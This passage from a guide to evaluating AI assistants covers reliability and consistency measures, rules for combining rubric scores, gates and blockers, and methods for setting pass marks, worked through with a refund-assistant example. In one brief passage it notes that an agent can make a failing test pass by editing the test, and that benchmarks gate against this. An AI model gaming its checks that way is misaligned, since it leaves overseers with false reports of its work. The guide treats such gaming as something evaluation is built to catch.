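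The usual estimate of pass^k from n runs is the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs out of ten, and only one contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. The formula is right on average, but with ten runs of one task its estimate of pass^8 can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so a reliable estimate needs many tasks, or many more runs than k.

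A developer may find a simpler report more useful. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those the agent always, sometimes or never solves. The refund assistant's "sometimes" list would show the developer which questions to work on.

### Asking the same question in other words

Customers rarely repeat a question word for word. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much rewording a question affects the answers of 13 models. The benchmarks were SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500 for mathematics. They turned off random word choice in the models' answers so that differences would come from the question's wording.

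GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new versions of the questions, some with a different sentence structure and others in a different tone, such as casual or formal. The team discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then checked that each remaining version asked for the same thing as the original, and a second model checked that the two questions implied each other. Five people also reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their judgments agreed with the automatic checks 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

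Rewording the questions mostly changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results.

Many answers can change while accuracy barely moves, because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of TruthfulQA right both in the original wording and by majority vote, yet 23% of the questions had a different result. Some of these differences were switches from a wrong answer to "I don't know", which also counted as changes on the two factual benchmarks.

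The highest figures come from very small models. The tested models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, two Llama 3 models, Qwen 2.5 7B and six Qwen 3 models, and the newest date from spring 2025. Larger models were generally more consistent, as were models that reasoned before answering. With reasoning turned on, the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen-3 32B got right in every wording rose from 44.1% to 69.8%. Current models probably do better, so a shop should measure its own assistant rather than rely on these percentages.

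The strictest figures may also overstate inconsistency. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the GSM8K problems right in the original wording, but only 70.0% right in every wording. People agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% were rewordings that changed the meaning, and such errors were independent, nearly half of all sets of eight rewordings would contain at least one. Some of the 24 lost points may therefore come from faulty rewordings. When the team also required GPT-5 to approve each rewording, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1's original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The general finding held, but bad rewordings had caused some of the instability.

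An evaluator who copies the method should have a person read every rewording, because similar questions such as "Can I return it?" and "Can I still return it?" may need different answers. Reading them all is manageable for ten versions of a few dozen refund questions.

### Stable answers and correct answers

Stability is some evidence of correctness. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how much the answers changed. They compared right and wrong answers using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stability score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that stability distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

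The average result across 16 models was 0.917 for simple arithmetic problems and 0.823 for SimpleQA, but only 0.597 for school statistics questions. Repeating the question gave slightly lower results on all three (0.861, 0.792 and 0.577), partly because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

A reply can score high for consistency and still be inaccurate. Reply 1 from the refund assistant scored 0.90 for consistency but 0.60 for accuracy. If the assistant gets the policy wrong, it will get it wrong for nearly everyone. A shop can use disagreement between replies to choose which ones to check first, but agreement can't replace checking against the policy.

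### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser's team tested reliability more broadly, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks, such as refunds and cancellations, from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier research had found errors in 24 of them.

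The models attempted each task five times. Where possible, the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied, partly because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which word comes next.

The team designed its measures so that a more accurate model would not automatically score higher. Outcome consistency gives a model the same score for consistently failing a task as for consistently passing it. For rewording, the team divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, as does one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36%.

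But that ratio misses changes that cancel out. If rewording makes five tasks fail and five others succeed, accuracy is unchanged and the model gets a perfect 1. Faghih and colleagues found this kind of instability, so an evaluator should also count how many individual results change.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Most models coped well with technical faults such as a failed connection, but sensitivity to rewording varied a lot between models.

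Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. But smaller models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for some of the high scores on GAIA's hardest tasks. The published version of the paper is the one to use when comparing scores, because an earlier draft misstated the outcome consistency calculation.

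The paper's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (how well a model's stated confidence matches its results). The team also measured safety, but treated it as a hard constraint instead of including it in the average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on average.

The numbers support that decision. If safety were one of four equal parts, a drop from 1.00 to 0.90 would lower the overall score by only 0.025, and a gain of 0.10 in consistency would cancel it out. Even the separate safety score can look reassuring. It is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that commits the worst possible violation in 1% of tasks still gets 0.99. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* avoids an overall score altogether and reports every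 measure separately. ("Combining the criteria into one verdict" deals with the general choice between averages and hard limits.)

### When answers should vary

Differences in phrasing do no harm, so the evaluator should compare only the deadline, the cost and the decision. Whether the assistant looks up the policy or the order record first usually doesn't matter to the customer either, although it may matter to an auditor.

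Other tasks need varied outputs. Rabanser's team gives the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. If the shop also uses a model to suggest advertising slogans, it should leave this kind of consistency out of the rubric for slogans. It may still want every slogan to be accurate about the product.

The refund assistant should also change its answer when the facts change. A customer who bought a kettle in a clearance sale may have fewer rights than one who paid full price, and a customer whose kettle arrived broken may have more. The evaluator has to check that two questions called for the same answer before counting different answers as a disagreement.

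## Combining the criteria into one verdict

A reply with scores for politeness, accuracy and consistency has three numbers, and the shop needs one decision. The rule that combines them can matter as much as the scores themselves. At a pass mark of 0.75, a weighted average passes all four of the refund assistant's replies, while one set of cut-offs passes only reply 3. (Some evaluators state no rule and leave the judge to weigh the criteria, a practice that "When raising one score lowers another" examines.)

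### Averages

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights themselves add up to 1:

combined score = w₁ × politeness + w₂ × accuracy + w₃ × consistency

With three equal weights, this is the ordinary average. Suppose the shop cares most about accuracy and chooses weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 instead. Reply 1 then scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.760.

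| Reply | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Friendly, wrong | 0.817 | 0.760 |
| 2. Curt, right | 0.800 | 0.855 |
| 3. Sound throughout | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| 4. Right this time, unstable | 0.750 | 0.775 |

Both averages are compensatory, meaning that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Reply 1 scores 0.25 lower than reply 3 on accuracy, but 0.15 higher on politeness and 0.10 higher on consistency, so with equal weights the friendly, wrong reply ties with the sound one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

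The shop's weights break the tie and move the curt reply from third place to first. They don't change any verdict, because all four replies reach 0.75 with or without them.

### A weight is an exchange rate

With these weights, 0.10 of accuracy adds 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the combined score, and 0.25 of politeness adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. In the original units, 0.10 of accuracy is two checklist points and 0.25 of politeness is one level on the five-level scale. The shop is therefore willing to let two more correct points make up for a drop from "neither courteous nor rude" to "impatient or dismissive".

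A rule such as "accuracy gets half the weight" is hard to judge until someone translates it into an exchange rate like this one. The rate also depends on how the evaluator rescaled each score. If the evaluator had divided the politeness ratings by 5, one level would be worth 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the same two checklist points would offset 1.25 levels instead of one.

A second calculation shows how bad a reply can be on one criterion and still pass. If a criterion has weight w and every other criterion is perfect, the others contribute 1 − w. With a pass mark of P, the reply passes when its score s on that criterion satisfies

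(1 − w) + w × s ≥ P, or s ≥ 1 − (1 − P) / w

| Criterion | Weight | Lowest score that can pass at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Consistency | 0.3 | 0.17 |

The formula gives a minimum politeness score of −0.25, so even a reply that insults the customer can pass. If it were perfect on the other criteria, it would score 0.80. A reply can also miss half the accuracy checklist and pass. To guarantee an accuracy of at least 0.80 through the average alone, the shop would have to raise the pass mark to 0.90, and all four replies would then fail.

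### Cut-offs and the minimum

An all-must-pass rule prevents these trades by giving each criterion its own cut-off. Suppose the shop requires:

politeness ≥ 0.60, accuracy ≥ 0.80 and consistency ≥ 0.70

Reply 1 fails on accuracy, reply 2 on politeness and reply 4 on consistency. Only reply 3 passes, although it doesn't have the highest score on any criterion. The section "Setting the pass mark" covers where the pass marks come from.

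The drawback is that a narrow miss on one criterion fails a reply that is excellent on the others. Reply 2 meets 19 of its 20 accuracy points, but its five politeness ratings total 16. A total of 17 would have raised its politeness score to 0.60, enough to pass. It would also have passed under the looser politeness cut-off of 0.50 discussed in "Scoring politeness".

Cut-offs produce a verdict but no ranking. An evaluator who wants a number as well can take the lowest of the three scores:

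combined score = min(politeness, accuracy, consistency)

Taking each reply's minimum score gives 0.60, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.40, so again only reply 3 reaches 0.75. But this method treats scores on different criteria as directly comparable, and these scores aren't. It ranks the curt but correct reply below the friendly but wrong one because 0.55 is less than 0.60. Using a separate cut-off for each criterion avoids this comparison.

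### The geometric mean

The geometric mean falls between an average and a set of cut-offs. It multiplies the scores and, for three criteria, takes the cube root:

combined score = (politeness × accuracy × consistency)^(1/3)

The geometric means for the four replies are 0.801, 0.778, 0.816 and 0.699. Reply 3 now leads and reply 4 fails, because uneven scores lower the geometric mean. Halving any one score multiplies the result by about 0.79, and a zero on any criterion makes the result zero.

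It still lets high scores on some criteria make up for a low score on another, though. Reply 1 passes with an accuracy of 0.60, and it could pass with an accuracy of only 0.42 if its other scores were perfect.

The weights can be applied as exponents, giving politeness^0.2 × accuracy^0.5 × consistency^0.3. Replies 1 to 4 then score 0.743, 0.838, 0.825 and 0.725, so only replies 2 and 3 pass. A shop that cares most about accuracy might like those verdicts, but it shouldn't rely on the formula to keep producing them, because reply 1 would pass with one more correct checklist point.

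### Gates and blockers

Some faults shouldn't be offset by high scores on other criteria. A gate is a condition that carries no weight but sets the whole score to zero if the reply fails it. A blocker caps the score instead.

Suppose the shop adds a gate against stating a return deadline later than the real one, and reply 1 makes this mistake. Its score drops from the weighted average of 0.760 to 0. Suppose the shop also makes a consistency score below 0.70 a blocker with a cap of 0.60. Reply 4 then drops from 0.775 to 0.60. Only replies 2 and 3 pass, with unchanged scores of 0.855 and 0.825.

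A blocker fails a reply only if the blocker's cap is below the pass mark. With a cap of 0.80, reply 4 would keep its score of 0.775 and pass. When the cap is below the pass mark, a blocker and a gate give the same verdict on a single reply, but a gate lowers the average score across many replies more than a blocker does.

Rabanser's team kept safety out of its reliability average for a similar reason, as "Scoring consistency" describes.

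### ExpertCrowd-SWE: partial credit with limits

Three benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 show how much the choice of rule affects results. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested seven models on 100 programming tasks. Engineers who knew the code wrote each task and its grader, which typically has ten weighted criteria. The score for a run is:

- 0, if any gate fails;
- the weighted sum or the cap, whichever is lower, if a blocker fails;
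- the weighted sum, otherwise.

If an output meets criteria worth 0.85 but fails a blocker that caps the score at 0.60, it receives 0.60. An output that meets criteria worth only 0.45 and fails the same blocker still receives 0.45, because the cap lowers only scores above 0.60.

Each model attempted each task five times.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
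| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

If only full credit counted, the last four models would all be between 1% and 4%, and the benchmark would say little about how they differ. With partial credit they range from 32% to 40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. This is a good reason to use partial credit for comparing models. It is a poor basis for accepting their work, since a project can't use two thirds of a repair. Someone who needs finished code should look at the right-hand column, where the best model succeeds about one time in four. (The team chose tasks that current models find hard, so the rate on everyday work is probably higher.)

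Blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of runs, and gates set another 2.3% to zero. Without either, Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and the ranking of the models would have stayed the same. The effect on individual runs was much larger, with capped runs losing an average of 0.21 to 0.27, depending on the model. One gate requires the agent to leave the project's own tests untouched, because an agent can make a failing test pass by editing it.

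The team also tested its graders before using them. Each grader had to score the engineer's solution 1.0 and the unchanged code 0. For 30 tasks, the grader also had to reject deliberate cheats, and for 35 it had to accept valid solutions that differed from the engineer's. A shop could test its combining rule the same way by writing an ideal reply, an empty one and a polite one with a false deadline, then checking that the rule passes only the first.

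### GDP.xlsx: every criterion required

Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, used the strictest rule. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 questions about spreadsheets, each with a rubric of yes/no criteria. With K criteria, each marked 1 or 0:

share met = (sum of the marks) / K

An attempt passes only if this share is exactly 1. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median pass rate was 19.3%.

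Models with these pass rates can still have met most of the criteria. The rubrics have about 11 criteria on average. If a model had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 11 only 57% of the time (0.95^11). A pass rate of 38.3% corresponds to about a 92% chance on each criterion. This is only a rough guide, because errors tend to occur together.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also compounds the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of met criteria, again independently, a perfect answer to a question with 11 criteria would fail about 20% of the time. This rule therefore requires a more accurate judge than averaging does.

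The strictness makes sense in this benchmark because many questions ask for a complete list, and 39 of the 70 rubrics require the answer to include every correct item and nothing else. One question asked which form codes record that a patient is housebound or has arthritis. GPT-6 Astra gave only genuine codes, each with the right value, but found just three of the eight codes for housebound patients. The attempt met four of the seven criteria, so partial credit would have given it 57%, even though someone who used the list would have missed patients without knowing it.

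Partial credit would also have given points to an empty answer. About a third of the 791 criteria either forbid a particular error or apply only if the answer mentions something, and an empty answer meets those automatically. But it can't pass a whole question, because every rubric has at least one criterion that requires content. The yes/no version of the refund assistant's politeness scale has a similar weakness, since an empty reply contains neither blame nor insults.

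### The EU AI Act Q&A Challenge: eight measures in one score

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a contest for assistants that answer questions about the European Union's AI law. Five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems answered 110 questions, each with up to five correctness criteria. The organisers reported both loose correctness, the share of all criteria met, and strict correctness, the share of questions whose answers met every criterion.

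| Assistant | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 95.4% | 89.1% |
| Ansvar AI | 95.1% | 90.3% |

The loose and strict measures rank the top two contestants differently. This can happen when one assistant spreads its errors over more questions. For example, two assistants might each answer ten questions, with each answer scored on five criteria. If the first misses one criterion on each of three questions, it scores 94% on the loose measure and 70% on the strict one. If the second misses four criteria on one question, it scores 92% and 90%.

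The gaps in the contest amount to about one criterion and one question, which is too little to show which assistant is better. The reversal also appeared only in easy mode. In hard mode, where a simulated user challenged each answer, Ansvar AI led on both measures.

Virgolin and colleagues calculated an assistant's overall score as the geometric mean of eight measures: loose and strict correctness, loose and strict accuracy of the legal references, brevity of the answer, brevity of the reference list, tone and speed. They chose the geometric mean because one serious failure can make an assistant unusable. The speed score starts at 100 and drops by a point for each second of waiting, so an assistant that always took more than 100 seconds would get 0 for speed and therefore 0 overall, even if every answer were correct.

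With a geometric mean, a score of zero on any one measure makes the overall score zero, so whoever designs the measures has to choose their zero points carefully. A rule that fails slow answers is sensible for someone who needs quick ones, but a lawyer who would wait two minutes for a correct answer would want a different rule.

The geometric mean penalises a low score fairly mildly if the score is above zero. One anonymous contestant scored only 15.9 for speed in the easy mode. The ordinary average of its eight scores is 67.9, compared with 68.4 for the other anonymous contestant. Their geometric means are 61.4 and 64.9, so the gap widens from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

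All eight measures count equally, but three concern references and only two concern whether the answer is correct, so citing the law properly counts for more than answering correctly. Splitting one quality into several equally weighted measures increases that quality's weight, perhaps unintentionally.

Tone made up an eighth of the overall score but barely separated the assistants, since none scored below 94.5% for it in any run of the judge. A criterion like this may work better as a pass-or-fail requirement, which would fail the few rude answers and rarely affect decent ones.

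### HealthBench: points for and against

Weights can also be negative. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses 48,562 criteria written by doctors to give points for desirable content and deduct them for undesirable content. The scorer adds up these points and normalises the total, with no minimum that a response must reach. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes this method as compensatory, meaning that points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another.

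A fixed deduction has less effect on the score as the rubric's total grows, whereas a gate fails the reply whatever the total. For example, a refund rubric could give 5 points for the deadline, 3 for the postage cost and 2 for the return label, and deduct 8 for promising a refund that the policy rules out. A reply that gets all three details right but makes the false promise earns 2 of 10 points, or 0.20. If the rubric offered 40 points for correct content, an otherwise perfect reply with the same false promise would earn 32 of 40, or 0.80, and pass at 0.75.

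The number of points assigned to each criterion is also open to question. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set its weights without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another.

The current successor is HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) still used in November 2026. It has 525 cases based on questions doctors ask in their work, and doctors wrote a separate rubric for each. Its score runs from 0 to 100, and the scorer deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This adjustment matters in any scheme that adds up points, because a longer response has more chances to collect them.

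At the benchmark's launch, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported scores of 59.0 for OpenAI's clinical assistant and 43.7 for doctors' answers. A score of 44 out of 100 on this scale is therefore not a failing grade in the ordinary sense, and the doctors' answers would, on average, fall below a pass mark of 75.

### Does weighting improve agreement with people?

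Several 2026 studies tested weights by giving a judge two responses and checking whether the preferred one had the higher combined score. Yang and colleagues did this on six benchmarks, changing only the weights and keeping the criteria and the judge's yes/no marks the same.

In their method, a model compares two criteria at a time and picks the more important one. It sees each pair in both orders, and a pick counts only if it is the same both times. The more important criterion should then get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. Suppose the multiple is 2, and that accuracy beats consistency and politeness, while consistency beats politeness. Each criterion's ratios, including 1 for itself, have these geometric means:

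- accuracy: (1 × 2 × 2)^(1/3) = 1.59
- consistency: (½ × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 1.00
- politeness: (½ × ½ × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63

Dividing each by the total of 3.22 gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, almost the same as the shop's. For longer lists of criteria, the method uses the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which gives the same answer for three criteria. If the picks fit together badly, for example because they put A above B, B above C and C above A, the model compares all the pairs again.

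These weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 72.0% to 76.2%, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 5.79%. Yang's team chose the multiple and the limit on inconsistency separately for each benchmark, which may have made the gains look slightly larger. Asking a model for all the weights at once was less effective, and did worse than equal weights on two benchmarks.

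In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) weighted criteria by how certain the judge was. They asked the judge about each criterion in six wordings, took the majority verdict, and gave more weight to criteria on which the answers agreed. With three recent judges and five benchmarks, this beat equal weights every time, by 1.5 to 13.4 points. Part of the gain came from the majority verdict, which often helped even without the weights.

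This method suits ranking better than a pass mark. The weights change from one reply to the next, so the shop has no fixed rule for how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A criterion can also lose weight because it is hard to judge, even if it is very important. If the judge can't tell whether a refund deadline is right, the shop should have a person check it instead of letting accuracy count for less.

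*From Structure to Validity* concludes that the rule for combining criteria adds little once the criteria are sound. With the criteria and the judge's marks held constant, other ways of combining the marks gained at most 0.27 points over the study's basic method and lost as much as 1.67.

The results can be reconciled because the basic method in that study already gave each criterion an importance score from 1 to 5, so the study never tested equal weights. Yang's team also tested one of the study's alternatives, which reduces the weight of overlapping criteria, and found that it beat equal weights on all six benchmarks. The studies suggest that rough importance weights add a few points and that refining them adds very little.

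The quality of the criteria matters far more than their weighting. When Pan and colleagues replaced human-checked rubrics with model-generated ones, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 79.1% to 53.8%, with equal weights and Qwen 3.8 Max as judge. Weighting the criteria recovered only 1.3 points of that loss. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their time on the wording of the criteria.

All of these studies measured whether the better of two responses got the higher score, not whether the right responses passed. Weights can correctly rank reply 3 above reply 1 and still give both a passing score, as the shop's weights do, so the evidence on weighting does not remove the need for cut-offs or gates.

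Experts don't always choose sensible weights either. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria in expert-written rubrics were essential, then compared its judgements with the rubrics' weights. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. In some of these cases, the experts may have been right and the model wrong.

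The same study calculated the highest score a response could get on each rubric while failing one essential criterion. The average across rubrics was 95%. Such high scores are almost unavoidable with long rubrics, since each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5%.

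## Setting the pass mark

The shop in the refund example has no reason for its cut-offs of 0.60 for politeness, 0.80 for accuracy and 0.70 for consistency, or for its pass mark of 0.75. Changing one of these numbers slightly can change a verdict. For example, reply 2 would pass if the shop lowered the politeness cut-off to 0.55. To justify a number, the shop needs people's judgement of which replies are good enough, an estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake does, or preferably both.

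### How examiners justify a cut-off

Exam boards have had to set pass marks for decades. Under professional standards in the United States, an organisation that runs a high-stakes test should show that its pass mark separates competent candidates from incompetent ones, rather than choose a figure such as 70% without evidence. It usually does this through a study with a panel of 5 to 15 experts.

In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this person would get each question right. The organisers average the experts' estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the score they expect from a borderline candidate.

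This method suits the refund assistant's accuracy checklist. The panel would imagine a reply that is only just good enough to send and estimate the chance that it meets each of the 20 points. If the average estimate is 1.0 for six essential points, 0.8 for ten useful ones and 0.5 for four minor ones, the total is 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 points, which gives a cut-off of 16 / 20 = 0.80. A reply could still reach that cut-off while missing an essential point, so any point the panel rates at 1.0 is a candidate for a gate.

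Panels often revise their estimates after seeing one another's and some real results. In a simpler version, each expert decides only whether a borderline reply would meet each point. This is quicker but can distort the pass mark. If an expert thinks a borderline reply has an 80% chance of meeting each of 20 points, the ordinary method adds up the probabilities and gives a pass mark of 16. The yes/no version gives 20, so only a perfect reply would pass.

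Two other methods start from the people taking the test. In the borderline group method, experts pick out candidates whose ability they consider borderline, and the median score of that group becomes the cut-off. In the contrasting groups method, experts sort candidates into those who should pass and those who should fail. The cut-off is the score at which the two groups' score distributions cross.

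Exam boards can struggle to find enough suitable candidates for these methods, but a shop's AI assistant can produce as many replies as the staff are willing to read. Judging a whole reply is also easier than guessing how likely an imaginary reply is to contain a certain sentence.

### Contrasting groups for politeness

To set its politeness cut-off, the shop asks experienced staff whether they would be happy to send each reply, considering only its manner. They work without seeing the judge's scores and continue until they have found 50 acceptable replies and 50 unacceptable ones. The evaluator then looks up the scores. Each score is an average of five ratings, so it moves in steps of 0.05.

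| Politeness score | Acceptable replies | Unacceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or less | 1 | 29 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.70 or more | 26 | 0 |

Unacceptable replies outnumber acceptable ones at scores up to 0.55, and the reverse is true from 0.60 upwards, so the cut-off is 0.60. It fails 8 acceptable replies and passes 2 unacceptable ones, making 10 mistakes in total. A cut-off of 0.55 would make 11 mistakes, and the 0.50 considered in "Scoring politeness" would make 15, including 13 unacceptable replies that pass.

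One mistake in a hundred is a weak reason to prefer 0.60 to 0.55. The borderline group method sets the cut-off at the median score of the replies the staff found hardest to classify, which might well have been 0.55. Different methods often give different cut-offs, and here reply 2 would pass at 0.55 but fail at 0.60. The shop can defend either number, but it should choose the method before it sees which replies pass.

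The cut-off still depends on the judgement of the staff who sort the replies. Staff who would send any reply that isn't insulting would produce a lower cut-off than staff trained in a luxury hotel. But the shop gains a record of who sorted the replies and what they were asked, so someone who disagrees can repeat the exercise with other people.

### Penalty points in translation

Many translation companies judge text by counting errors instead of awarding marks. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that grew out of a European research project in the early 2010s, gives them a shared list of error types, including accuracy, terminology and style. A reviewer labels every error in a translation with a type and a severity. Under a common weighting, a minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. Users can also multiply the points for error types that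 matter more to them.

Longer texts have more room for errors, so the reviewer divides by length:

penalty rate = 1,000 × penalty points / number of words

If a 250-word translation of the shop's returns page has three minor errors and one major one, it gets 8 penalty points, or 32 per 1,000 words. It passes if the shop and the translator have agreed on a limit of 40. MQM lets them choose the limit because a legal contract needs a lower one than an internal memo.

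Many users also fail a text automatically for a single critical error, because otherwise the result would depend on the text's length. Suppose a translator's only mistake is turning "30 days" into "60 days". In a 250-word text, the 25 points for this error produce a rate of 100, and the text fails. In a 1,000-word text, they produce a rate of only 25, and the text passes. The automatic fail works like the gates in "Combining the criteria into one verdict".

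In a chatbot reply of only 60 words, one major error gives a rate of 83, two minor errors give 33 and three give 50, so a limit of 40 just means "no major errors and at most two minor ones". A team that marks short replies would do better to use that rule instead of the rate, which padding could also lower.

The severity weights also need a justification. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark machine translations with MQM, and tried several weights for major errors. They chose 5 because it ranked the translation systems stably while still distinguishing between them. That is a good reason for someone comparing systems, but a buyer setting a pass limit needs to know whether five minor errors harm a reader as much as one major error, and the stable ranking doesn't establish that.

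### Putting a price on each mistake

The contrasting groups method treats a false pass (an unacceptable output that passes) and a false fail (an acceptable output that fails) as equally bad. Once people have labelled a set of outputs, the shop can instead weight each kind of error by how bad it is and choose the cut-off with the lowest weighted total.

Suppose staff have labelled 200 replies, 120 as acceptable and 80 as unacceptable. The evaluator tries three cut-offs on the judge's combined score and gives each false fail a penalty of 1.

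| Cut-off | False fails | False passes | Cost if both count equally | Cost if a false pass counts 5 times | Cost if a false pass counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 126 | 486 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 184 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 62 | 70 | 100 |

The best pass mark is 0.7 if a false pass is as bad as a false fail, 0.8 if it is 5 times as bad, and 0.9 if it is 20 times as bad. The labels and the judge's scores are the same in all three cases, so further testing can't show which pass mark is correct until someone decides how bad a false pass is compared with a false fail.

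That decision doesn't have to be precise. Call the cost of a false pass r. The totals for 0.8 and 0.9 are equal when

24 + 8r = 60 + 2r, so r = 6

The same calculation for 0.7 and 0.8 gives 1.125. The shop should use 0.8 for any r between about 1.1 and 6, and 0.9 for any r between 6 and 30. Above 30, the shop should fail every reply and in practice leave refunds to people, because that gives a lower loss (120 units) than a pass mark of 0.9.

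If staff check every reply that fails, the estimate of r must account for the cost of checking unacceptable replies. Suppose a check costs £2 and an unacceptable reply that reaches a customer costs £12 on average. Letting an unacceptable reply through costs £10 more than failing it and paying for the check, so r is 5 rather than 6. At a pass mark of 0.8, staff check 96 replies for £192 and the 8 false passes cost £96, for a total of £288. The totals for 0.7 and 0.9 are £412 and £300.

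The shop can also make this choice one reply at a time, using the break-even calculation for answering or declining in "Scoring factual accuracy". Passing a reply is cheaper when its probability p of being acceptable satisfies

p > r / (1 + r)

So p must be above 50% when r is 1, above 83% when r is 5 and above 95% when r is 20. Of the 34 replies that scored from 0.7 up to 0.8, 18 (53%) were acceptable. From 0.8 up to 0.9, 36 of 42 (86%) were acceptable, and from 0.9 upwards, 60 of 62 (97%) were. At r = 5, only the groups from 0.8 upwards are above 83%, which is why a pass mark of 0.8 had the lowest cost.

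The shop has to check labelled replies to see how often those in each score range were acceptable, because a judge's score isn't itself the probability that a reply is acceptable. Replies that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were acceptable about half the time, so the shop can't set a cut-off of 0.83 just because the formula gives 83%.

Some organisations would rather set a target for the share of passing replies that are acceptable than put a price on a mistake. At a pass mark of 0.7, 114 of the 138 passing replies are acceptable, or 83%. This share rises to 92% at 0.8 and 97% at 0.9, but the share of all replies that pass falls from 69% to 52% and then 31%. Of these pass marks, only 0.9 would meet a target of 95%, and it would leave more than two thirds of the replies to staff.

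### When a judge uses only a few scores

In November 2026, Alves and Vermeersch measured this trade-off between accuracy and workload in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026). A small language model answered questions, and several methods scored how likely each answer was to be correct. Answers that scored at or above a cut-off would be used automatically, and a person would review the rest. Of the 10,705 answers in the test, 81% were correct.

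One method, a judge, produced only 13 different scores for all 10,705 answers. Another, which asked the model to state its confidence along with its answer, produced eight. With 13 scores, there are at most 13 useful places for a cut-off. Moving the cut-off past a score switches every answer with that score between pass and fail, and smaller moves have no effect.

For each method, the study looked for a cut-off at which the accepted answers reached a target accuracy, and reported the share of all answers accepted at that cut-off.

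| Method | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Random forest that reads only the text | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
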